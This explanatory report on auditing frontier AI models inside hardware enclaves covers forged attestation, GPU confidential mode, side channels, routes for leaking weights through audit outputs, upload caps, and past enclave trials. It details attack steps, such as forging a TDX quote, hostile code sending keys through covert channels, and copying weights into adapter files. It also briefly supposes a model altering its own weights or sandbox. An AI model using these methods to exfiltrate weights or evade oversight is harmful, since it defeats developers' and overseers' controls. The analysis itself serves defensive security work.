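A dishonest company hosting an audit could use TEE.fail to extract the provisioning key from one of its own Intel servers. It could then attack the audit with a forged quote and a borrowed GPU report. Researchers have demonstrated both of these, but nobody has demonstrated an attack on a real AI audit.

The developer and the auditor agree on the audit software and calculate its expected measurement. The host needs a copy of the software to load it, so the host can also calculate the measurement. The host then runs a modified copy on an ordinary server with no enclave, and puts the developer's encrypted weights on the same machine.

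When the key server asks for attestation, the modified software generates a key pair and builds a TDX report around the public key. The host signs the report with an attestation key that it has certified using the stolen provisioning key. For the GPU, it forwards the verifier's random number to a protected GPU on another machine and returns that GPU's report. The key server then makes its checks:

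| Check | Why the forged report passes |
|---|---|
| Do the signatures lead back to Intel's root key? | Intel issued a genuine certificate for the stolen key |
| Has Intel revoked the certificate? | Intel doesn't know about the theft |
| Is the firmware up to date? | The key came from an up-to-date machine |
| Is debug mode off? | The host wrote "off" in the report |
| Does the measurement match the agreed software? | The host copied in the expected value |
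| Does the report contain the right random number? | The host built the report after receiving the number |
| Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | The report comes from a real GPU on another machine |

The key server encrypts the weights key with the public key from the report and sends it. The host has the matching private key, so it can decrypt the weights key and then the weights. It now has a complete copy of the model on an ordinary machine, and the filter on the audit's results does nothing to prevent this.

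To avoid suspicion, the host could then run the auditor's tests as agreed and sign the final statement with the same attestation key. The results would be accurate, and the developer's records would show that it had released its own key to an approved enclave.

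## How well do GPU enclaves protect a model's weights?

If attestation works as intended, the weights reach a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode and stay in its memory for the rest of the audit. Their safety then depends on whether anyone can read that memory or the traffic in and out of it. NVIDIA first offered confidential mode on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The mode relies on a firewall around the GPU's memory and on encrypted communication with the CPU.

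### How NVIDIA's design works

On an ordinary server, the host can read a GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU sets most of its memory aside as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading it. The GPU's processing cores use the weights there in plaintext. Once a core has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside that region. This applies to an auditor's code too, so a hostile GPU program can't write the weights directly to memory that the host can see.

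Three small processors inside the H100 GPU manage its protection, according to a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU System Processor's firmware. The GPU System Processor takes commands from NVIDIA's driver and agrees on encryption keys with it. The third, SEC2, appears to set up the protected region, sign the GPU's attestation reports and erase memory that programs no longer need.

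The driver runs inside the CPU's confidential virtual machine. When the GPU starts, the driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a master secret and derive 44 session keys from it. Six protect communication with the GPU System Processor, and six protect messages to SEC2. The other 32 protect bulk data, which moves through eight copy engines with four keys each.

The weights should reach the GPU as follows:

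1. Software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights, so they are in plaintext inside the CPU enclave.
2. NVIDIA's software encrypts them with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

Data leaving the GPU takes the same route in reverse. The encryption includes a counter that goes up with every message, so the GPU rejects an old ciphertext if the host replays it. This gives the connection the freshness that the CPU's own memory encryption lacks. If someone resets the GPU to get at its contents, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it.

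### Why a broken CPU enclave exposes the GPU

An attacker who can read the CPU enclave's memory could copy the weights as they load. The enclave also holds the session keys for as long as the GPU is in use. An attacker who recorded the encrypted traffic in the staging buffer during loading, but could read the enclave's memory only later, could still take the keys and decrypt the weights. Deleting the weights from the CPU's memory after loading would not prevent this.

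An attacker who controls the software in the enclave could use the driver to copy the weights back out, so they don't need a recording.

RMPocalypse, Fabricked and DDRop can let a host read the contents of a confidential virtual machine in plaintext. **Each could therefore expose the weights even if the GPU itself has no flaw.** Attacks that only watch which memory the enclave uses are less of a threat to the session keys. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's software encrypts with the CPU's built-in AES instructions, which avoid the memory lookups that TDXRay exploited in old AES code.

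### What the H100 study found

Gu and colleagues tested a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. They gave one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, because their system supported only one in confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers but not the GPU's firmware or the main CUDA software, which programs use to run work on the GPU. The researchers added logging to the open drivers, observed the closed software through modified libraries, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

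Researchers first tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million fields in the GPU's control registers, as a hostile host would. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned a value. With it on, 1,042 did, and almost all the rest returned zero. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA doesn't document what these 1,042 fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are all harmless. The researchers did not try to change the registers in this test.

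The researchers then traced six paths that data takes between the CPU enclave and the GPU.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can see or change | Did the study find weights exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Instructions to the GPU System Processor and its replies | Unencrypted metadata, which the host can also alter | No |
| Driver memory transfers | Small pieces of data that the driver reads or writes | Timing that reveals the size of a transfer | No |
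| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | When a fault happens | No |
| Unified memory | Tasks such as updating the GPU's page tables | Unencrypted queue pointers and completion signals in one channel | No |
| Memory erasure | Signed commands to wipe memory | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host can forge | No |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

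The driver's commands leak the most about the GPU's activity. Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's development kit to decode 1,588 types of command and found that the GPU and driver encrypt the contents but not the headers. A host can find the command queue in memory, see which entry is active, and sometimes infer the type of command from its length. By changing the queue's pointers, the host may also be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity, but they did not use it to read the GPU's memory.

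The researchers recorded 4,394 of the driver's memory transfers to look for timing leaks. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host that watches the command queue could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, but could not learn what they contained.

**None of these findings exposes weights, but the weights travel by the CUDA path, which the researchers could observe least.** They saw the CUDA software fetch the right kind of keys and inferred that it uses them to encrypt bulk data.

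Asad and Grunseid provide some support for that inference, though they were studying performance on a newer Blackwell server. They copied 8.25 gigabytes from a GPU to the CPU and counted 17,505 decryption operations covering 8.44 gigabytes, slightly more than they had copied. This is good evidence that NVIDIA encrypts bulk transfers, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in how the closed software handles keys, or smaller pieces of data being sent unprotected.

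### Hopper and Blackwell compared

Frontier models are too large for one GPU, so their security also depends on the links between GPUs. A model with 200 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 200 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPUs in a server exchange data over fast links called NVLink, which Hopper GPUs like the H100 don't encrypt.

NVIDIA's first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later option, Protected PCIe, allows several GPUs but encrypts only the traffic between them and the CPU. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, unencrypted to preserve performance. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes a safer but slower alternative, in which the GPUs communicate securely through the host.

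Someone who tapped the links between GPUs, or the switches that connect the GPUs, would mostly see intermediate results while the model was answering prompts. Fine-tuning exposes more, because the GPUs also exchange gradients and, in some common set-ups, the weights themselves. An auditor who wants to fine-tune a large model on H100s would therefore need a host that the developer trusts not to tap the hardware.

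Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid ran their eight-GPU tests with this encryption turned on, so it works in practice, but they did not test whether an attacker could get around it.

It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the H100 does not encrypt its memory and that the Blackwell B100 does. But no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, so the paper includes no test of it. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink. They also say they did not audit security. A developer that depends on memory encryption should ask NVIDIA to confirm it for the exact GPU and software.

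Unencrypted memory is less dangerous on a GPU than it would be on a CPU. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sealed in the same package as the GPU, not in removable modules, so an attacker can't simply fit an interposer. They would have to open the package, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Reportedly encrypted, but neither paper tested this |
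| NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Several GPUs in one enclave | Possible with later software, over unencrypted links | Eight GPUs tested over encrypted links |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted staging buffers | Encrypted staging buffers |

Both generations use staging buffers. A planned replacement, Trusted I/O, would let the GPU access the confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Linux gained initial support for this link encryption in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's server still used staging buffers in June. Trusted I/O would leave fewer chances for software to send something unencrypted by mistake. The weights would still pass through the CPU enclave, so an attacker who broke that enclave could take them.

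### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Other researchers have attacked GPUs directly, mostly GPUs that don't support confidential mode. The most serious of these attacks exploit Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. If a program accesses one row of memory cells often enough, cells in nearby rows can lose their charge and flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

*GPUHammer* (2025) produced eight Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, then used Rowhammer to take control of memory on the same type of GPU. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory. The researchers flipped a bit in one of their program's page-table entries so that the entry pointed to another of the program's page tables. They could then edit that table to reach any address in the GPU's memory, including the weights of a language model in another process.

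GPUBreach then attacked the host server. NVIDIA's driver failed to check data from the GPU in dozens of places, and the researchers exploited one of these gaps to gain root access to the server.

*GPUHammer* tested its attack with error correction off, but NVIDIA recommends turning it on as a defence. The A6000's error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it can fail when three are wrong. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammered memory much harder and produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as *GPUHammer*. With error correction on, it caused 94 detectable errors and one that the GPU wrongly treated as repaired. After about four days of preparation, the attack could take over the GPU's memory in under two minutes.

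None of these researchers demonstrated an attack with confidential mode on. The A6000 predates the feature, and *GPUBreach* lists its own effect on confidential mode as "Unknown." The H100 and other GPUs used for frontier models also use HBM, a different kind of memory from the A6000's. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 and *GPUThor* found none on an A30, both of which use HBM. Neither paper reports testing the H100 or B200. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect GPUs from both generations.

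In an audit, a Rowhammer attack would have to come from code running on the GPU, and the host can't run its own code on a GPU assigned to the enclave. The threat is therefore a hostile auditor who is allowed to run custom GPU programs, since one who can only send prompts has no practical way to hammer chosen memory rows. If the auditor's code can already read the weights, it doesn't need Rowhammer, but the auditor still has to get the weights past the filter on results.

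GPUBreach's attack on the driver could matter more because, in confidential mode, the driver runs inside the CPU enclave along with the filter. If the attack worked there, the auditor's code could gain root access to the enclave and switch the filter off. A malicious host might also be able to exploit the driver's missing checks, because the driver reads command headers from memory that the host can change. Neither GPUBreach nor the H100 study reports testing the driver attack in confidential mode, and it would be sensible for NVIDIA to look for bugs there.

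### Timing attacks between GPU users

Two attacks from late 2026 let one customer of a shared server spy on another. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and the victim use separate GPUs, each with its own memory, but both GPUs can also use the server's main memory. The attacker repeatedly times reads of their own data in main memory. These reads slow down when the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of main memory, apparently because the hardware has to look up more addresses.

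The slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating text, so it reveals the length of the answer. When the attack could separate one request from the next, as it did in six of nine runs on the larger models, its estimates had a correlation of up to 0.99 with the true lengths. The attack could sometimes also detect refusals, because they tend to be short. Detection worked best on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and failed on Mistral-7B, which usually answered the prompts.

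The attack works only if the victim writes steadily to main memory at more than about 2 gigabytes per second. This can happen when a model is too large for its GPU and part of it stays in main memory. A standard serving system that moved data in short bursts leaked nothing the researchers could detect.

The channel reveals a victim's activity but not its weights. However, a program working with the attacker can send information through it by writing to memory for a 1 and pausing for a 0. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second this way with almost no errors. At that speed, hostile audit code that had obtained a 256-bit encryption key could send it out in about 13 seconds, bypassing the results filter.

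Song and colleagues did not test confidential mode, which might weaken the signal. Confidential mode uses encrypted staging buffers, and they found no signal when transfers went through ordinary staging buffers. Placing the two customers' GPUs and data on different memory controllers also reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. For an audit, the developer could insist on renting the whole server to keep other customers off it, but the host could still detect the signal with a program on the CPU.

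Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, attacked NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each part of the CPU's memory and moves busy pages closer. Customers on separate partitions of the GPU share these counters, so one can detect another's activity. The researchers could tell which language model a neighbour was running with about 90% accuracy and estimate its input length to within about five tokens on average. Two cooperating programs could communicate at about 8,500 bits per second, more than 400 times as fast as in Song and colleagues' attack.

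NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse. Their threat model assumes that customers in separate containers share one driver, whereas in confidential mode each virtual machine runs its own. The counters may also work differently in confidential mode, since Gu and colleagues found that on the H100 it reuses the counter registers to report memory faults. Not sharing the GPU during an audit prevents the attack.

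NVIDIA tries to limit timing attacks in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that it disables detailed profiling and restricts the usual way of timing GPU programs. But they could still use the GPU's global timer, which Song and colleagues used for their measurements, so the restrictions alone would not stop that attack.

| Attack | GPU attacked | What the attacker gets | Shown with confidential mode on? |
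|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* (2025) | A6000 | Bit flips in GPU memory | No, the A6000 predates it |
| *GPUBreach* (2026) | A6000, error correction off | All GPU memory, including weights, and root access to the host | No, the A6000 predates it |
| *GPUThor* (2026) | A6000, error correction on | Control of GPU memory and root access to the host | No, the A6000 predates it |
| *PAGE404* (2026) | GH200 | A neighbour's model type and input length | No, the attack assumes a shared driver |
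| Song and colleagues (2026) | RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO Blackwell GPUs | Answer lengths and some refusals | No |

### What closed firmware hides

None of these studies extracted weights from a GPU in confidential mode, which is encouraging, but outsiders have been able to examine only part of the system. The firmware on all three of the H100's security processors is closed, as is the CUDA software that handles the weights. Even basic facts about the design are uncertain, such as which processor performs attestation. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA named the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but SEC2 in its patents.

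Researchers have also had little time to study the newest hardware. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft and Google offered the H100 in confidential mode for production use. Results for the H100 may not apply to Blackwell, because NVIDIA has changed how some of the security processors start.

A lack of published attacks should reassure a developer more if researchers were likely to find any flaw that existed. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the firmware has a serious flaw. If outsiders had an 80% chance of finding such a flaw and found nothing, the developer's estimate should fall to about 17%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should fall to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but research on closed firmware is probably closer to the 10% case.

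Google's reviewers confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in TDX using Intel's source code. Gu and colleagues had no comparable access to NVIDIA's firmware. They could show that the host sees little of the data crossing the connection to the GPU, but they could not check whether the code on the GPU handles that data safely.

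## How much of a frontier model could an attacker take through each weakness?

A frontier model's weights are so large that copying them through a slow leak could take longer than a lifetime. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this size might make weights much easier to secure than emails or source code. An encryption key is only a few hundred bits long, so its size doesn't protect it in this way.

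A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1,000 gigabytes. Dividing that size by the speed of a leak gives the time needed to copy the model. Three of the speeds below are round numbers chosen for illustration, and researchers measured the other two in the GPU timing attacks described earlier.

| Speed of the leak | Where the figure comes from | Time to copy a 256-bit key | Time to copy the model |
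|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits per second | Measured by Song and colleagues | 13 seconds | About 12,700 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | Illustration | A quarter of a second | About 254 years |
| 8,500 bits per second | Measured in *PAGE404* | 0.03 seconds | About 30 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Illustration | Under a millisecond | About 93 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | Illustration | Under a millisecond | About 2.2 hours |

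Both measured channels need help from the victim's side, such as hostile audit code, and nobody has shown either one working in confidential mode. CounterSEVeillance needed no such help, but it recovered an RSA key at only about 9 bits per second. At that speed, extracting a trillion-parameter model would take almost 30,000 years.

Compressing the weights first would let an attacker take them faster. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, much further than developers normally do, then repaired the damage with extra training. The model's score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%, and the repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. If a trillion-parameter model compressed as well, the 93 days in the table would fall to about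 13, and the 30 years to just over four.

It is unclear whether it would. A 7-billion-parameter model lost five points on the same test even at 3 bits per parameter, although Brown and colleagues gave it much less repair training. They found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they did not fully test whether that model still worked.

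### Which weaknesses put the whole model at risk

Copying speed hardly limits a host that steals the weights key or obtains it with a forged attestation report, because the encrypted weights are already on its disks.

A host with full control of the confidential virtual machine can copy the weights directly. It can also take the weights key or the GPU session keys from memory, which is quicker.

| Weakness | What the attacker gets | Is the whole model at risk? |
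|---|---|---|
| Theft of the enclave's private key or the weights key | A few hundred bits | Yes, if the attacker has the encrypted weights |
| Forged attestation | The weights key | Yes, if the attacker has the encrypted weights |
| Full control of the virtual machine (RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BREAKFAST, and DDRop on TDX) | Everything in its memory | Yes |
| Hidden signals from hostile audit code | 20 to 8,500 bits per second in published tests | Only fragments, unless the code sends a key |
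| Tracing memory use (TDXRay) | Prompts | No |
| Timing another customer's GPU | Answer lengths, model type | No |
| Single-stepping a neural network in SGX | Number and types of layers | No |

The last row comes from *DNN Latency Sequencing*, which treats a network's architecture as valuable intellectual property. A developer might want to keep it secret, but a rival who learned it would still have to train the model.

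A side channel belongs in the first row if an attacker can use it to recover a key that gives access to the weights. The developer should therefore worry most about side channels in the code that receives and unlocks the weights, which runs briefly at the start of the audit.

### HyperTheft: rebuilding a network from repeated ciphertexts

One attack did recover working weights without a key. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploited deterministic encryption to build substitutes for neural networks running inside an enclave.

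A network's weights stay the same while it runs, but it keeps writing intermediate results to the same places in memory. Ordinary decimal results would rarely repeat exactly, but many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0. Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 1 and 3 by a weight of −2. ReLU turns both results, −2 and −6, into 0, so the host sees the same ciphertext twice. With a weight of 2, the results are 2 and 6, and the ciphertext changes. The pattern of repeats therefore depends on the weights.

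This pattern doesn't contain enough information to work out each weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a hyper-network, a network that produces the weights of another network. They trained it on networks of their own that handled the same type of input as the victim, such as natural photographs, but sorted it into different categories. When they gave it the pattern from an unfamiliar network, it produced weights for a simpler network that could do the same job.

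The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's structure or send it any inputs. They can copy a two-category classifier after watching it run once, while a ten-category classifier takes at least ten runs. Training the hyper-network took about seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU.

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and reported accuracies of 77% to 97%. In the hardest test, which had ten categories of photograph, a single shallow substitute was right only 68% to 73% of the time. Combining the votes of 21 substitutes raised this to 91% to 94%, about as accurate as the original.

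These networks were far smaller than a frontier model. Most were image classifiers, such as LeNet and ResNet, and one predicted share prices. Yuan and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, which is closer in design to a language model, but recovered only its attention layers and treated the rest as public. For the smaller networks, they simulated recording the ciphertexts because the tool they needed didn't yet work with AMD's latest firmware.

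The method would be hard to extend to a large language model because it builds a separate substitute for each category, and a language model chooses among many thousands of possible pieces of text at every step. A frontier model would also run on GPUs, which keep most intermediate results in their own memory, where the host can't read them. Even on a CPU, an attacker would need an interposer to record the ciphertexts if the chip hides them from the host's software.

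Nobody seems to have extended this work to language models. *Kraken* (March 2026), a study of electromagnetic leaks from neural networks, still described extracting a language model's weights as "uncharted territory."

Other researchers have found weaknesses in systems that put only part of a language model in an enclave and send the heaviest calculations to an unprotected GPU. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports that the usual ways of disguising the weights on that GPU share a flaw. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes attacks on designs that save time by reusing a precomputed secret. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the whole model inside CPU and GPU enclaves.

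### How an audit's own results can carry weights

An auditor may not need to break the enclave to extract information about the model, because the audit has to release results. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe an enclave audit that gives the auditor limited access to activations and gradients, among other measurements. They add that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

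**Activations** can reveal weights if the auditor sees the numbers going into a layer and the numbers coming out. Suppose one output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by a secret weight, and the auditor records two cases:

1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ = 8

3 × w₁ + 1 × w₂ = 9

Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 fit both equations. A layer with 16,000 inputs needs about 16,000 such cases, which the auditor could get from roughly 12,000 words of text. Rounding makes the answer less exact. The auditor also needs the values going into and coming out of the same set of weights, so a tool that released activations from only one point in each layer would make the calculation much harder.

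Stealing weights this way requires taking more data than the weights themselves contain. If the layer also has 16,000 outputs, it contains 256 million weights, which take up 256 megabytes at 8 bits each. The activations needed to solve for them would take up about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits each.

**Gradients** can reveal weights more directly. A gradient measures how much the output changes when each input changes. In the same example, it is 2 for the first input and 3 for the second, which are the weights. In a deep network, a gradient mixes the weights of many layers, so separating them is harder.

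Auditors with black-box access can learn some weights too. Brown and colleagues cite work in which Carlini and others recovered a model's exact final layer through the ordinary API that paying customers use.

**Adapters** are small sets of extra weights that an auditor can train instead of changing the whole model. In the most common method, LoRA, the adapter for each large table of weights is the product of two narrow tables:

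new weights = original weights + B × A

If the original table is 16,000 by 16,000 and the narrow tables are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has 512,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the original's 256 million. At that ratio, an adapter for a trillion-parameter model would be about 2 gigabytes.

Honest training code calculates the adapter from the model's gradients, so the adapter reflects the original weights only indirectly. Hostile training code could copy original weights into the adapter file, and about 500 such files would hold the entire model. A reviewer would struggle to notice, because copied weights and a real adapter are both tables of decimal numbers that look much alike. The auditor can test an adapter inside the enclave, so it usually doesn't need to be released.

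*Kraken* points out that when a company adapts a public model, an attacker needs to steal only the adapter. A frontier developer's base model is secret, so an adapter alone would be much less useful. But an attacker who had already stolen an earlier version of the model might need only the changes made since then.

### How a cap on output limits the loss

A cap on the total data leaving the enclave limits all of these leaks, even if nobody recognises them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have taken more than that over the network, whatever method they used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it still works when other defences fail. In May 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among the measures it uses to protect its weights.

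Suppose the developer lets 100 megabytes leave the enclave each day during a 30-day audit. The auditor can take out at most 3 gigabytes in total. How much of the trillion-parameter model this could contain depends on how well the weights compress:

| Size of the stolen copy | Most that could leave in 30 days | Time to take all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (8 bits per parameter) | 0.3% | About 27 years |
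| 144 GB (1.15 bits, tested on a small model) | 2.1% | About 4 years |
| 12.5 GB (0.1 bits, not fully tested) | 24% | 125 days |

These figures are for an auditor who fills the whole allowance with stolen weights. To avoid suspicion, the auditor would have to hide the weights among genuine results. Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of normal-looking output can carry hidden data.

The bottom row suggests that a limit of 100 megabytes per day is too high if extreme compression works. At 1 megabyte per day, even the smallest copy would take 34 years to extract, and the auditor could still take out about 160,000 words of results every day.

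A cap this low would rule out exporting raw activations. If each of 100 layers produces 16,000 activations at 2 bytes each, one token generates 3.2 megabytes, so even the 100-megabyte cap would cover only 31 tokens. The auditor would have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and export a summary. For example, the classifier described earlier, which tests whether the model has registered the user's politics, would be about 32 kilobytes if it read one layer.

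Commercial services can't set such low limits because they have to send answers to millions of users. Redwood Research guessed there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent theft from such a service by attackers who hadn't got past its physical security. An audit needs to release much less, so upload limits should be more likely to prevent theft during one.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking the answers as well. A trusted copy of the model repeats the calculation with the same random seed, and the checker flags words that the model would have been unlikely to choose. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1,000-gigabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. However, the method doesn't detect leaks from a model designed to reveal its weights. A hostile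 auditor could try to fine-tune the model to do this, so an audit that allows fine-tuning still needs a cap.

**A cap that protects the weights doesn't protect the key that decrypts them.** Brown and colleagues cite a method that hides up to 5 bits in each word of ordinary text. At that rate, a 256-bit key would fit into 52 words, and a host working with the auditor could then decrypt the weights. The enclave should erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and prevent the audit code from accessing the GPU's session keys.

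The cap also limits only the data that passes through it. If a channel as fast as the one in *PAGE404* worked in confidential mode, audit code could use it to send a cooperating host about 92 megabytes a day, almost doubling the 100-megabyte allowance.

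## How have enclave audits been run so far?

Few organisations have tried to audit an AI model inside an enclave, and every trial so far has left out something that would make a real audit risky for a frontier developer. Most used models whose weights were already public. In the one trial with secret weights, the developer owned the cloud and the evaluators only sent prompts.

### A rehearsal with public data

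OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data its users can't see, ran a small test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests.

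The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100. Each organisation kept its files on its own server until both had approved the test code and checked the enclave's attestation using verification services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The results went to the researcher who had started the job.

The main result was how long people took to agree. The process lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but the computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing, reviewing and approving a very simple test.

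The trial revealed little about security. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a frontier developer would probably want to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about a model, but left that problem to future research. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test did not protect either organisation's actual confidential material.

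### Google's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its proprietary models in an enclave. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluators can't see the weights and Google can't see the tests.

Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's software managed the approvals.

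The hardware was a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine on Google's cloud, according to the technical report by Trask and colleagues. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, so they probably take up less than 80 gigabytes, which is small by frontier standards. Anyone who knows the set-up can therefore infer a rough upper limit on the model's size, which some developers would rather keep secret.

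AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. The technical report gives no scores. It puts the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%, but that number comes from an NVIDIA article, not from the trial.

The evaluators had black-box access. They sent prompts and read answers, much as they could have through Google's ordinary service, except that Google was not supposed to see the prompts or answers. Nobody outside Google examined activations or gradients, or fine-tuned the model. The weights never left Google's infrastructure, so the trial mostly tested whether an enclave could protect the evaluators.

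#### How far the evaluators had to trust Google

That protection still depended on Google, which owned the cloud, helped to check the attestation, and ran Gemini partly on code that AVERI could not inspect. The plan had been to build the model entirely from open-source operations that both sides could check against an approved list. Trask and colleagues report that replacing Google's own operations would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly went ahead with some of the code closed to it.

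The operating system had a similar gap. Nobody outside Google can rebuild the exact file, because the build uses Google's private signing keys. Google does publish the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the way Google builds it.

Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude. They add that even a cloud company that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data in plaintext. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks contradict this second claim, and neither needed Intel's cooperation.

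The technical report doesn't mention side channels. This is a serious omission for a trial meant to keep prompts secret on TDX, because Google had known since November 2025 that TDXRay could reconstruct prompts. Nobody has tried TDXRay on this set-up, and it might not have worked. But the evaluators would have needed to rule it out or block it before treating the enclave as secure against Google.

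Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models. They write that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, the measurement would stop matching and the machine would halt. An ordinary measurement covers only the software that an enclave starts with, so this would require additional software that keeps checking while the model runs.

None of this suggests that Google read the prompts, and the evaluators had better protection than a promise not to keep logs would have given them. The trial also showed that a large company's lawyers and security staff will approve such an arrangement. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than overcoming any loss of speed, which matches what OpenMined found in 2024.

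### Reading the internals of an open model

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has focused on audits that go beyond prompting a model. This work began with *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which argued that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks.

Pour Demain later proposed an architecture for doing this, which McCann-Sayles and Verma summarise. The auditor's code would run beside the model in an enclave, behind controls that restrict and monitor what leaves. The auditor could use four techniques:

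- **Activation capture** records the model's activations.
- **Representation steering** changes some of those values during a run to see how the model's behavior changes.
- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, and records which parts they choose.
- **Input gradients** show which parts of a prompt had the most influence on an answer.

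*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* seems to describe the same design. It gives examples of what such an audit might find: abilities that a model suppresses during tests, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove completely. It also describes three hosting arrangements that differ in whom each side has to trust, so a developer who objects to one might accept another.

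In 2026, Pour Demain tested part of this design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The test ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, using an enclave service sold by Tinfoil. Pour Demain read the model's activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, and also demonstrated its controls on who could use the model and what they could take out.

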